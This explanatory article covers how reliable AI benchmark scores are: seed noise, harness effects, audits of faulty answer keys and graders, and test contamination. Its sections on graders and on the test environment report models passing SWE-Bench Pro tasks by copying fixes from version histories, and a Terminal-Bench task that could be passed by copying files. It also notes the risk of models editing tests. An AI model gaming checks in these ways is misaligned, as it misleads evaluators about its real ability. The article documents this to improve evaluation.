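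To measure how unstable the scores were, they first ran nine models with 20 different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices), and AIME'24 scores varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature could also change a score by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers changed it by up to 8, even when averaged over several seeds. Switching between two evaluation programs didn't change one model's score of 26.6 percent but lowered another's from 22.2 to 17.7 percent. That drop amounts to four of 90 answers (three runs of 30 problems), so it could well be chance.

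Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested the models under one standard set-up, using ten seeds for the smallest benchmarks. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent over their starting model. In the retest, the starting model averaged 28.7 percent on AIME'24, and the three OpenRS versions averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7. The largest gain, 2.6 points, has a standard error of about 2.9 points, estimated from the variation between runs.

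Random variation does not obviously explain the original OpenRS result, since its developers averaged 32 answers per problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute many of the gains in this field to unclear comparisons and unreported variation. A new model can easily seem better than an old one if the two were tested with different set-ups.

Some of the progress was real. DeepScaleR, which had the same starting model as OpenRS, averaged 37.0 percent. That lead of 8.3 points is about three standard errors, and DeepScaleR was also 8 points ahead on the 2025 problems. Developers had built other models on the same base using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Most of these showed no significant gain or one that did not carry over to the 2025 problems. Models trained to imitate the written reasoning of stronger models improved more consistently. Rerunning the models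 let Hochlehnert and colleagues show which gains lasted, whereas readers might have dismissed all these results if the team had only shown that AIME'24 is noisy.

### What the harness changes

Evaluators sometimes fail to reproduce even their own earlier scores because they have since improved the harness. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, computer environments and token limits of its SWE-bench Verified set-up. It then retested important models, and their scores rose significantly. Since all three parts changed at once, the increase can't be attributed to any one of them. Epoch AI gave the new set-up its own version number and now leaves older results out of its default graph. Otherwise, someone comparing a model tested in January with one tested in March could mistake the effect of the upgrade for progress in AI.

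The new set-up gives the model tools for running commands, editing text and applying patches. It allows up to 2 million tokens of new input and output per item, which models rarely reach unless they get stuck in a loop. The environment has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the part of each project's version history that contains the human fix. The prompt includes an instruction not to change the tests. Without it, a model might reasonably rename a function and update the tests to match, then fail because the grader uses the original tests.

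The 16 items that Epoch AI leaves out have technical problems, such as tests that need network access. Developers have also left out items, though not always the same ones. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. To see whether leaving out items affects scores, Epoch AI recalculated another evaluator's score for GPT-5 Mini without the 16 items, and it fell from 59.9 to 59.8 percent.

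The harness made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness had held back the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI switched on one setting that retains the model's reasoning between requests and another, called compaction, that condenses long conversations. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

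ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, where the model has to keep its own notes, and with an adapter that preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 percent with the adapter, at about $19,000.

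The choice of harness also affected how much reasoning effort seemed to matter. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort, and it scored higher with no reasoning (35.2 percent) than at low effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every level.

Newer models show the same gap. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with an adapter and 70.3 percent with the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore led by 2.5 points with an adapter and 20.5 points with the standard harness.

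### A common harness or each model's best

The case for a common harness is that it makes scores comparable. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, puts every model in the same thin harness without model-specific guidance. The paper's reason is that developers optimise their models for different harnesses, so an elaborate one would favour the models it was tuned for. Epoch AI adds that evaluators who customise the harness for each model risk tuning it to the test.

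But a thin harness can also favor some models over others. Leaving out a file-editing tool hurts only the models that learned to use it. Devstral Small 2, a coding model from Mistral, scored 68 percent on SWE-bench Verified in its developer's harness and 56.4 percent in the open-source one, according to Mavrin. Its score fell by about 12 points, while gpt-oss-120b's fell by 36 with the same open-source harness. Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified set-up partly avoids this problem by offering every model both the text editor that Anthropic's models use and the patch tool that OpenAI's use.

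If each model is run with its best set-up, evaluators have to decide how much help to allow. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, accepts general-purpose settings if they are open to all of a provider's customers and were not developed for the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost. By this standard, it is fair to retain a model's reasoning but not to use a harness that contains hints about the puzzles.

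The right set-up depends on the claim. ARC Prize uses one harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and another to measure how well a model performs with the features its provider built for it. It now publishes both scores with labels. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking with about 80 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with its provider's features. Without the labels, readers could wrongly conclude that Astra is well ahead, but it is about 10 points behind Fable in the standard set-up.

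The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, makes the opposite mistake. The adapter preserved and condensed the model's own work, but the model still had to solve the games. The 99.9 percent score is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can solve them under those conditions. The 62.7 percent score is also genuine, but it would be poor evidence that the model cannot solve the rest.

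The choice of set-up matters most when a low score is meant to reassure people. One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator chose the wrong tools or too small a token budget. An evaluator who wants to show that a model cannot do something dangerous therefore has to look for the set-up in which the model performs best, even if a common harness would be more convenient for ranking models.

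## Checking the questions, answer keys and graders

Some mistakes in a benchmark remain however many times it is rerun. LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, includes 96 cases in which a model has to work out how much tax somebody owes. The published scorer deletes decimal points before reading the amount, so it reads $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million and rejects it, although the reference answer is $259,487. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, corrected the scorer and regraded existing answers from three models. The share of accepted answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each model. Finding mistakes like this requires an item audit, in which somebody reads the questions, the answer key and the grader's decisions.

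### How an item audit works

Auditors first decide which items to read. A random sample lets them estimate the fault rate for the whole benchmark. For example, if 10 of 100 randomly chosen items are faulty, the overall rate is probably between about 5 and 18 percent. Many auditors pick suspicious items instead, such as those that good models fail, because this finds more faults per hour. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) describes a small review of 17 suspicious items and 10 controls. The reviewers judged 14 of the 27 answer keys invalid or unsupported by the source text, 10 sound and 3 borderline. Since most of the items were chosen because they looked suspicious, this result doesn't show that half of the remaining keys are bad.

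Reviewers also need to agree on what a correct answer is. RVL-CDIP, the standard test for classifying documents, consists of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, each assigned to one of 16 categories such as letter, memo or form. The creators never published definitions of these categories, so reviewers had no agreed way to decide whether a page labeled "letter" was really a memo. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, therefore wrote criteria for each category before they checked the labels.

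It is best if reviewers judge an item before they see a colleague's verdict or an AI model's analysis, since a fluent explanation of why an item is broken can be persuasive even when it is wrong. They then record the type of fault. In *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues use three types: ambiguous questions, incorrect answer keys and grading problems, such as a grader that expects "4" and rejects "4.00". Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, uses a finer list for a benchmark of 1,082 questions about long PDF documents, and corrected 106 of them:

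| What was wrong | Corrections |
|---|---|
| The recorded answer contradicts the document | 26 |
| The question contains a mistake, such as the wrong page or year | 19 |
| The question has two defensible readings and the key fits only one | 19 |
| The key omits part of the answer, or an equally correct form of it | 16 |
| The key is "not answerable", but the document contains the answer | 14 |
| The collection contains the wrong document | 10 |
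| The key gives an answer that the document does not support | 2 |

One of the wrong answers in the key concerned Amazon's allowance for returned goods, which fell from 156 to 62 in a year. That is a change of −60.3 percent, but the key omitted the minus sign. Zhang published a page reference or a calculation for nearly every correction, so readers can check the reasoning.

Auditors can't settle every disagreement. Zhang left about 95 items unchanged because nobody could prove the key wrong, although a capable system disagreed with it. Two teams have relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and their verdicts on whether the original label was right match for only 86 percent of the images. The error rate implied by their work is 11.1 percent for one team and 15.7 percent for the other.

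The last step is to rescore the models. If the auditor has changed only the answer key or the grader, the models' old answers can be reused. For example, the tax form in the RuleArena benchmark has a line that should read zero whenever a subtraction gives a negative result. The program that computed the reference answers entered −1,090 there, and so calculated a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. When Xiao and Cai corrected that step, 27 of 300 reference answers changed, and the gap they had observed between models narrowed without rerunning any models. But if the auditor changes the question, as Zhang did in 38 cases, the models have to answer it again.

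### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the 2024 screening for SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by limitations of the models or flaws in the benchmark.

OpenAI staff ran the o3 model 64 times and picked out the 138 problems that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent) had serious faults in the tests or the description. About 49 had tests that were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. About 26 had tests that were too wide because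 they checked for things that weren't in the description. The other seven had various faults.

An example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a project that checks Python code for mistakes. The issue is a request for a diagram-drawing tool to take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests check what its code does.

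The example of a wide test comes from sympy, a mathematics library. The models were asked to fix a function that solves $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$ for $x$ but misses the solution $x = 0$ when $a$ is divisible by $p$. The human programmer fixed this together with two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often made the requested repair correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues, which nobody had told them about.

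OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, both because of the faulty tests and because of evidence that models had memorised some of the fixes. The SWE-bench team's own *SWE-bench Verified* page describes the 500 problems as a subset for "reliable evaluation", with clear descriptions and correct tests. The original screening aimed for this, but the pylint and sympy examples are hard to reconcile with the page's description.

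### What a sample of hard items can show

It would be a mistake to conclude that 59.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified is broken. OpenAI audited the problems that o3 had trouble with, and a broken problem is much more likely to end up in that group than a sound one. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, uses a formula that helps here:

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here $f$ is the share of all items that the auditor selected, $\theta$ is the share of selected items that are faulty, $\pi$ is the share of faulty items in the whole benchmark, and $c$ is the share of all faulty items that the selection caught. For SWE-bench Verified, $f$ is 138/500, or 27.6 percent, and $\theta$ is 59.4 percent. Rearranging gives

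$$\pi = \frac{\theta f}{c} = \frac{0.164}{c}$$

If the engineers' judgments were right, at least 16.4 percent of the benchmark (82 of 500 items) is faulty, since $c$ can't be more than 1. If the selection caught only half of the faulty items, the figure would be about 33 percent.

Nobody reviewed the other 362 problems, so the audit gives no value for $c$. Most of them probably don't have tests that are too strict, since o3's solutions passed consistently. But they may have tests that are too lenient, which is hard to discover by studying failures. If reviewers read a random sample of 60 of the 362 and found six faulty, they could estimate that about 10 percent of this group is faulty, which would add 7 points and bring the total to roughly 24 percent.

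Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI put the error rate of SWE-bench Verified at 5 to 10 percent, and METR found that the tests rejected a valid fix in only one of 27 issues. METR's result is less of a contradiction than it seems, because one rejection in so small a sample is compatible with a true rate of up to 19 percent. METR also counted rejected fixes rather than faulty tests. A test that requires a function called `get_annotation` is faulty by OpenAI's standard, but a valid fix that uses that name will still pass.

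Epoch AI's range is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's minimum, unless the two organisations defined errors differently. OpenAI described its faulty problems as "extremely difficult or impossible" to solve, but that can't be literally true of all of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and OpenAI suspects that the model had memorised details in training. Most likely, a good solution can be rejected on at least a sixth of the problems, but the share of good solutions actually rejected is smaller.

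The same selection effect appears in image recognition, where Guo could measure it because people had relabelled every image. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet's validation set and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61 percent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 percent of the whole set. Only 11 percent showed a single, correctly labelled object, which is the kind of image a hard test is supposed to contain. By the formula, the images that every classifier got wrong include only about a fifth of all the wrong labels, so an auditor who checked only those images would find errors quickly but miss most of them.

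This also matters for people who build benchmarks, because they often replace a test that has become too easy with a harder one made from the items that current models fail, and those items are more likely to be mislabeled. ImageNet-Hard was built this way, and 32 percent of the images it took from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo found that the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time a selection rule halves the number of surviving images. Careful human selection afterwards seems to help. ImageNet-A also started from model failures, but its builders then had people pick out clear pictures of single objects, and its error rate is about 10 percent, no higher than ImageNet's.

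### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks. The best score on them rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent within eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, with much more help from AI than in its earlier audit.

An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts at the task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI had these reviewed in two separate ways:

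- AI agents examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and search the project's files, which helped them judge whether a competent programmer could have worked out a missing requirement from the surrounding code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the human fix before they looked at the AI analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent.

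Both reviews sorted faults into the same four types: tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out requirements the tests enforced, tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, and descriptions that were misleading. The Decoder reports that in one task from the OpenLibrary project, the description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

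The agents and the engineers mostly agreed that the tasks were faulty, but they agreed less about what was wrong with them. The engineers' fault types overlapped with the agents' in 74 percent of cases. The biggest difference was in weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1 percent. OpenAI summed up the two results as "about 30 percent". As with SWE-bench Verified, this is closer to a minimum than an estimate for the whole benchmark, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

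The best score suggests that models can pass some broken tasks. A score of 80.3 percent means the model passed 587 tasks. If 249 are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' lower count, it must have passed at least 56. It may have guessed unstated requirements, submitted incomplete work that a weak test accepted, or found the original fix. The faults in SWE-Bench Pro therefore both raise and lower scores, so adding the broken tasks back to a published score would not correct it.

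OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. It had received a warning much earlier. The day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, the researcher Jonathan Gabor published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an AI-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. According to one task's description, users should be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supply one. In another task, the original programmers had made an "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", and the tests require the same bug. Gabor found that lenient tests were very common. A random sample is useful for finding them because it includes tasks that models pass.

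A commenter on Gabor's post said they had audited the whole benchmark and found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter had reported this to the maintainers and received no reply.

Datacurve, a startup with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, published another audit in May 2026. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve chose 30 tasks at random, had ten model set-ups attempt each one three times, and used a language model to judge whether the code solved the problem. By that standard, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5 percent of the time and rejected correct ones 24 percent of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3 and 1.1 percent.

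VentureBeat adds the two SWE-Bench Pro figures to get an error rate of 32 percent, which is valid only if both are shares of all attempts. If 24 percent is instead the share of correct solutions that the tests rejected, and 8.5 percent the share of wrong solutions that they accepted, the overall error rate lies between the two. The result also comes from just 30 tasks and relies on an AI judge, which makes its own mistakes. Still, Datacurve sampled at random and reached roughly the same conclusion as OpenAI, Gabor and the commenter. It would be surprising if all four were wrong that SWE-Bench Pro has serious faults, even though they disagree about how many.

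### Wrong answers in the key

Faulty keys are easier to study in multiple-choice tests, where there is no code to run. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found errors in MMLU, some as simple as listing C as the answer when the question's source gives B. The 2025 version of the paper's corrected set, MMLU-Redux, covers 5,700 questions. The researchers estimated that 6.49 percent of MMLU's questions are faulty. Of the virology questions they examined, 57 percent were faulty.

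In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried a cheaper method, described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 on which all 12 models chose the same answer and the key had a different one. The key was wrong in 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. MMLU-Redux had already covered 34 of the 63, so 29 were new.

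One question is about how American net exports and GDP change when somebody in the United States buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall, but all 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because GDP counts only what a country produces. The purchase adds to spending and subtracts the same amount from net exports.

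The method raised few false alarms but missed many wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 keys among the 5,406 questions, and the models unanimously rejected only 34 of those 85 original keys, or 40 percent. Guo's formula gives a rough estimate of the total. If the method catches 40 percent of all wrong keys, the 63 confirmed errors imply about 158, or 2.9 percent of the questions. MMLU-Redux's figure of 6.49 percent is higher, but it also includes questions that are badly worded or have several correct answers.

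Questions written by experts can also contain such errors. More than 1,000 specialists contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions that offered contributors 500,000 dollars in prizes. Gabor reports in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that the research organisation FutureHouse later judged about 30 percent of the exam's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

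Larson and Leach reviewed all 400,000 pages in RVL-CDIP and found about 10.5 percent of the labels wrong, ranging from 1.5 percent for résumés to 31.3 percent for letters. A model that classified every page correctly should therefore score about 89.5 percent, but the best reported score is 98.8 percent. If the test pages have the same error rate as the rest, the model with that score must have reproduced almost nine tenths of the wrong labels.

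This is possible because the models train on 320,000 pages from the same archive. If the archive's cataloguers consistently filed a certain kind of page in the wrong category, a model can learn to do the same. Many test pages also have near-copies among the training pages. Wrong answer keys usually lower a good model's score on MMLU, but on RVL-CDIP a model can gain points by imitating the cataloguers' mistakes. A lead of a few tenths of a point on RVL-CDIP may therefore mean only that one model imitates those mistakes better than another.

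### Graders that accept wrong or copied work

Wrongly rejected answers tend to get noticed because developers have a reason to complain when their model loses points, but few developers investigate a pass. Auditors can find lenient graders by submitting answers they know are bad, as Xiao and Cai did with several benchmarks for AI agents. In one task, the agent must tell each manager what some equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai received full marks for replies that stated the correct cost but omitted or reversed the budget decision. Another task requires a schedule with gaps of no more than an hour, but the grader accepted gaps of up to 24 hours.

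A program can also reach the right answer through two errors that cancel out. In one tax case, Xiao and Cai found a reference program that counts a dependent father twice and leaves out the taxpayer, but still gives the correct total exemption of 4,000 dollars. This does no harm if people use only the final figure, but the programs are also meant for training models, which could learn the faulty reasoning.

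Some test environments contain the answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, models copied fixes from the version histories. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found that copied fixes accounted for about 18 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's passes in its sample, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied. DeepSWE's environments leave out the later version history. Gabor found a milder case in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. One task asks the agent to recover lost changes to a website and merge them, but the finished files are also in a folder that the agent can read. The tests compare only the files' contents, so an agent could pass by copying them without merging anything.

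In all these cases the model did produce the output and the output did pass, but the pass doesn't support the claim. The most direct way to find such cases is to read a sample of successful attempts from start to finish. People probably do this less often than they read test results because it takes longer.

### When corrections change the ranking

Correcting a benchmark nearly always changes the scores. Whether it also changes the models' ranking depends on how much their results on the faulty items differed. If a grader rejects correct answers from every model, as LegalBench's tax scorer did, fixing it may raise all the scores by similar amounts and leave the ranking unchanged.

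If an auditor changes a share $\epsilon$ of the answer keys, the gap between two models' scores can shift by at most $2\epsilon$, because each change can turn one model's answer from right to wrong and the other's from wrong to right. Yue and Vance's 63 corrections make up 1.2 percent of their questions, so they could overturn a lead of half a percentage point, but not one of more than about 2.3 points.

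When models' scores are close together, correcting a benchmark's errors can change their ranking substantially, as happened with GSM8K. Truong and colleagues cite research that found about 5 percent of its questions invalid, more than twice the maximum that Cobbe and colleagues had estimated. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom among the models compared before the correction and second afterwards. Zhang's general explanation for such jumps is that a wrong answer key doesn't affect the score of a weak model that would have missed the question anyway, but it lowers the score of a strong model that answered correctly.

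Yet ImageNet-Hard has a far higher error rate, and its ranking of models hardly changed when Guo rescored its ImageNet images against the objects that people had found in them. The best model's accuracy changed by 1.0 point, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. The share of faulty items is therefore a poor guide to how much a ranking will change. The change depends on whether the faults affect some models more than others and whether the models' scores were close to begin with.

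Researchers often summarise such comparisons with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the number of places that model $i$ moved. It equals 1 if the order stays the same. If ten models each move by no more than two places, $\rho$ is at least 0.76. But suppose that one of the ten jumps from eighth to second, as DeepSeek-R1 did on a list of unstated length, and the six models it overtakes each drop one place. Then $\rho$ is 0.75, almost the same. A high rank correlation is good evidence that the overall order has survived. Somebody who is choosing between two particular models should look at how far those two moved.

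Replacing a benchmark can also change a ranking. The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis swapped SWE-Bench Pro for DeepSWE in its coding index, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. DeepSWE has different tasks, longer solutions and different tests, so the change doesn't show how much the faults in SWE-Bench Pro had lowered Codex's score.

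### Using AI models as auditors

Having experts review all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions would be very expensive, but AI models make it affordable to look at every item at least once. For Terminal-Bench 2, Gabor gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. The builders had already put each task through an average of three hours of human review, but Claude still rated 15 tasks 3 or lower. Gabor checked these and found that ten had genuine faults and two were false alarms. He lacked the expertise to judge the other three.

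Statistics can further narrow the search for flawed questions. Truong and colleagues assume that a benchmark's questions all measure one ability. If so, models that do better overall should also do better on each question, and a question that strong models fail but weak ones pass may be flawed. They compute three statistics based on this assumption from existing results. A language model then screens the flagged questions before experts review those that remain. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84 percent of the top-ranked questions were flawed.

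Some checks don't require any judgment about the right answer. Xiao and Cai searched a benchmark of rule violations for groups of records that give the model identical text but have contradictory labels. They found 60 such groups in the test set. If a model always gives the same answer to the same text, its answers will not match at least 61 of those labels, whichever ones are right.

The main weakness of AI-assisted auditing is that it depends heavily on models disagreeing with the answer key. If the models agree with a wrong key, nothing looks suspicious. They may have made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, or learned the key in training. Yue and Vance's method missed 60 percent of the known errors because the models did not unanimously object to them, and it would do even worse on RVL-CDIP, where models reproduce most of the wrong labels.

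On hard tests, disagreement between the models and the answer key is also weaker evidence that the key is wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compares sets of eight AI answers to medical questions with the answer keys. Unanimous answers contradicted the key 13.4 percent of the time on MedQA and 79 percent of the time on the much harder MedXpertQA. The answers were unanimous on 29 percent of MedXpertQA's questions, so on about 23 percent of the whole test, all eight answers were identical and contradicted the key. The comparable figure in Yue and Vance's study of MMLU was 1.3 percent. Some of those keys may be wrong, but the models may equally well share a misconception, and counting matching answers can't show which.

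*From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong, and treats them as needing review, not as confirmed errors. One is clearly faulty because it refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. For another, the models chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the answer key has checking the pulse, and only a clinician could decide which is right.

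AI and human reviewers found errors in a much larger share of FrontierMath's problems than earlier estimates had suggested. Those estimates put the error rate at 7 to 10 percent, according to Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, it released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI reports on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page that these changes addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

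AI review finds errors that experts missed, but it is weak evidence that the remaining items are sound. An auditor who wants to claim that they are should have people review a random sample of the items the AI passed, including some for which every model's answer matched the answer key.

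## Finding out whether models have seen the questions

A benchmark with good questions and a correct answer key can still mislead if a model has already seen the questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks. When given one of these tasks, Baidu's model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then produced the next four in order, each with its reference solution. It even repeated the misspelling "examble" from the original. None of this text was in the prompt.

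Evaluators have several ways to detect contamination like this, but they find it much harder to work out how many points it added to a score, which is what anyone relying on the score needs to know.

### How test items reach training data

Language models train on enormous collections of web text, which can include benchmarks by accident. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, traced how this happens. Some benchmarks, such as SWE-bench and collections of AIME problems, consist of material that was already online. People also reuse benchmark items in quizzes or new benchmarks, as happened with GSM8K, or quote them in papers and blog posts, as happened with GPQA. For coding benchmarks, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the discussions of an issue, its reference patch and its tests may also be public.

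Text can give away the answer to a benchmark question without matching its wording exactly. One multiple-choice question asks what a red-tailed hawk is most likely to swoop down on. Xu and colleagues found a research paper that contains the sentence with the correct answer, a gecko, already filled in. Translations and paraphrases can also give away answers.

Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using its items. Qin and colleagues call this "benchmaxxing" and use "benchleaking" for cases where the items themselves enter the training data. Benchmaxxing may teach a real skill, but it can raise the benchmark score more than it improves the model elsewhere. Bean and colleagues point out that something similar happens even when developers act in good faith, because they keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark and drop the others. Over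 time, their methods come to fit that test.

Finally, an agent with web access can look up the questions and answers during the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) lists this as "search-time contamination". Changing the training data would not prevent this, so the remedy is to restrict network access.

### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to look for the items in the text. Xu and colleagues made 46 terabytes of web text searchable and looked for questions from 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculated

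$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of pieces that occur in the text}}{\text{total number of pieces}}$$

A question counted as "dirty" if $\eta$ was at least 80 percent. In a filtered collection of web text up to 2022, 27.7 percent of the sampled MMLU questions were dirty. For GSM8K, the share was 0.2 percent in that collection and 5.5 percent in a web crawl from January 2025. In most cases the correct answer appeared along with the question.

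An exact search misses a question if somebody has changed a few words. It can also match unrelated text when a question is short. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" turned up in a dialogue that had nothing to do with the benchmark. The bigger obstacle is that developers rarely disclose their training data, even for models that anyone can download (*When Benchmarks Leak*, 2026). A match in public web text therefore shows only that a model could have seen the question.

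Benchmark authors can make filtering easier by adding a canary string, a long random sequence that occurs nowhere else, to their files. Developers can then remove every document that contains it from their training data. If a model can complete the string, it has probably trained on such a document. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for canary strings and password protection for published items. But a canary protects only the copies that include it, and someone who quotes a question in a blog post will usually leave it out. The method also relies on developers choosing to filter.

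### Asking a model what it remembers

Without the training data, an evaluator can try to get a model to recite the items. OpenAI did this in February 2026 for SWE-bench Verified, using GPT-5 to question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure for each task was as follows:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the gold patch and the tests.
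2. It questioned the other model for up to 15 turns. It could change the instructions and the questions, and could also write the first words of the model's reply.
3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had come out and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 adapted its approach as it went along.
4. If the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
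5. OpenAI staff reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

OpenAI concluded that every model it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. Given only the ID of a Django task, Gemini returned the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the right line numbers, which it probably could not have done without having seen the fix. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Much of the fix follows from that hint, but the model also mentioned that the fix covers a missing password.

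Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix deleted these lines, so they were already in the project's public code, and an agent can read them during the test. This shows that the model memorized some of Astropy's code, but it is weak evidence that its training data included the solution.

Comparing a model's recall of benchmark items with its recall of similar material helps show whether it has seen those items before. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites research in which leading models reproduced SWE-bench patches far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark. This difference is better explained by exposure to those particular patches than by a good memory for code in general.

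OpenAI did not report how many tasks received a "strong" rating. Even if it had, the number would not show how much the scores were inflated, because a model may have memorized a fix that it could have written anyway. Memorization clearly helped on one Django task, whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI traced this detail to Django's release notes, so the model could have learned it without being trained on SWE-bench. When OpenAI applied its probe to SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

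Qin and colleagues used a simpler method on four base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. They showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out its complete question, any options and the stored answer. The table compares their results with those from Xu and colleagues' search of the January 2025 crawl.

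| Benchmark | Dirty in web crawl | Written out by ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Written out by DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.5% | 6.9% | under 0.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 14.6% | 85.4% | 0% |
| GPQA | 0.9% | 34.6% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 5.5% | 80.1% | 0.8% |
| HumanEval | 0% | 96.3% | 9.1% |

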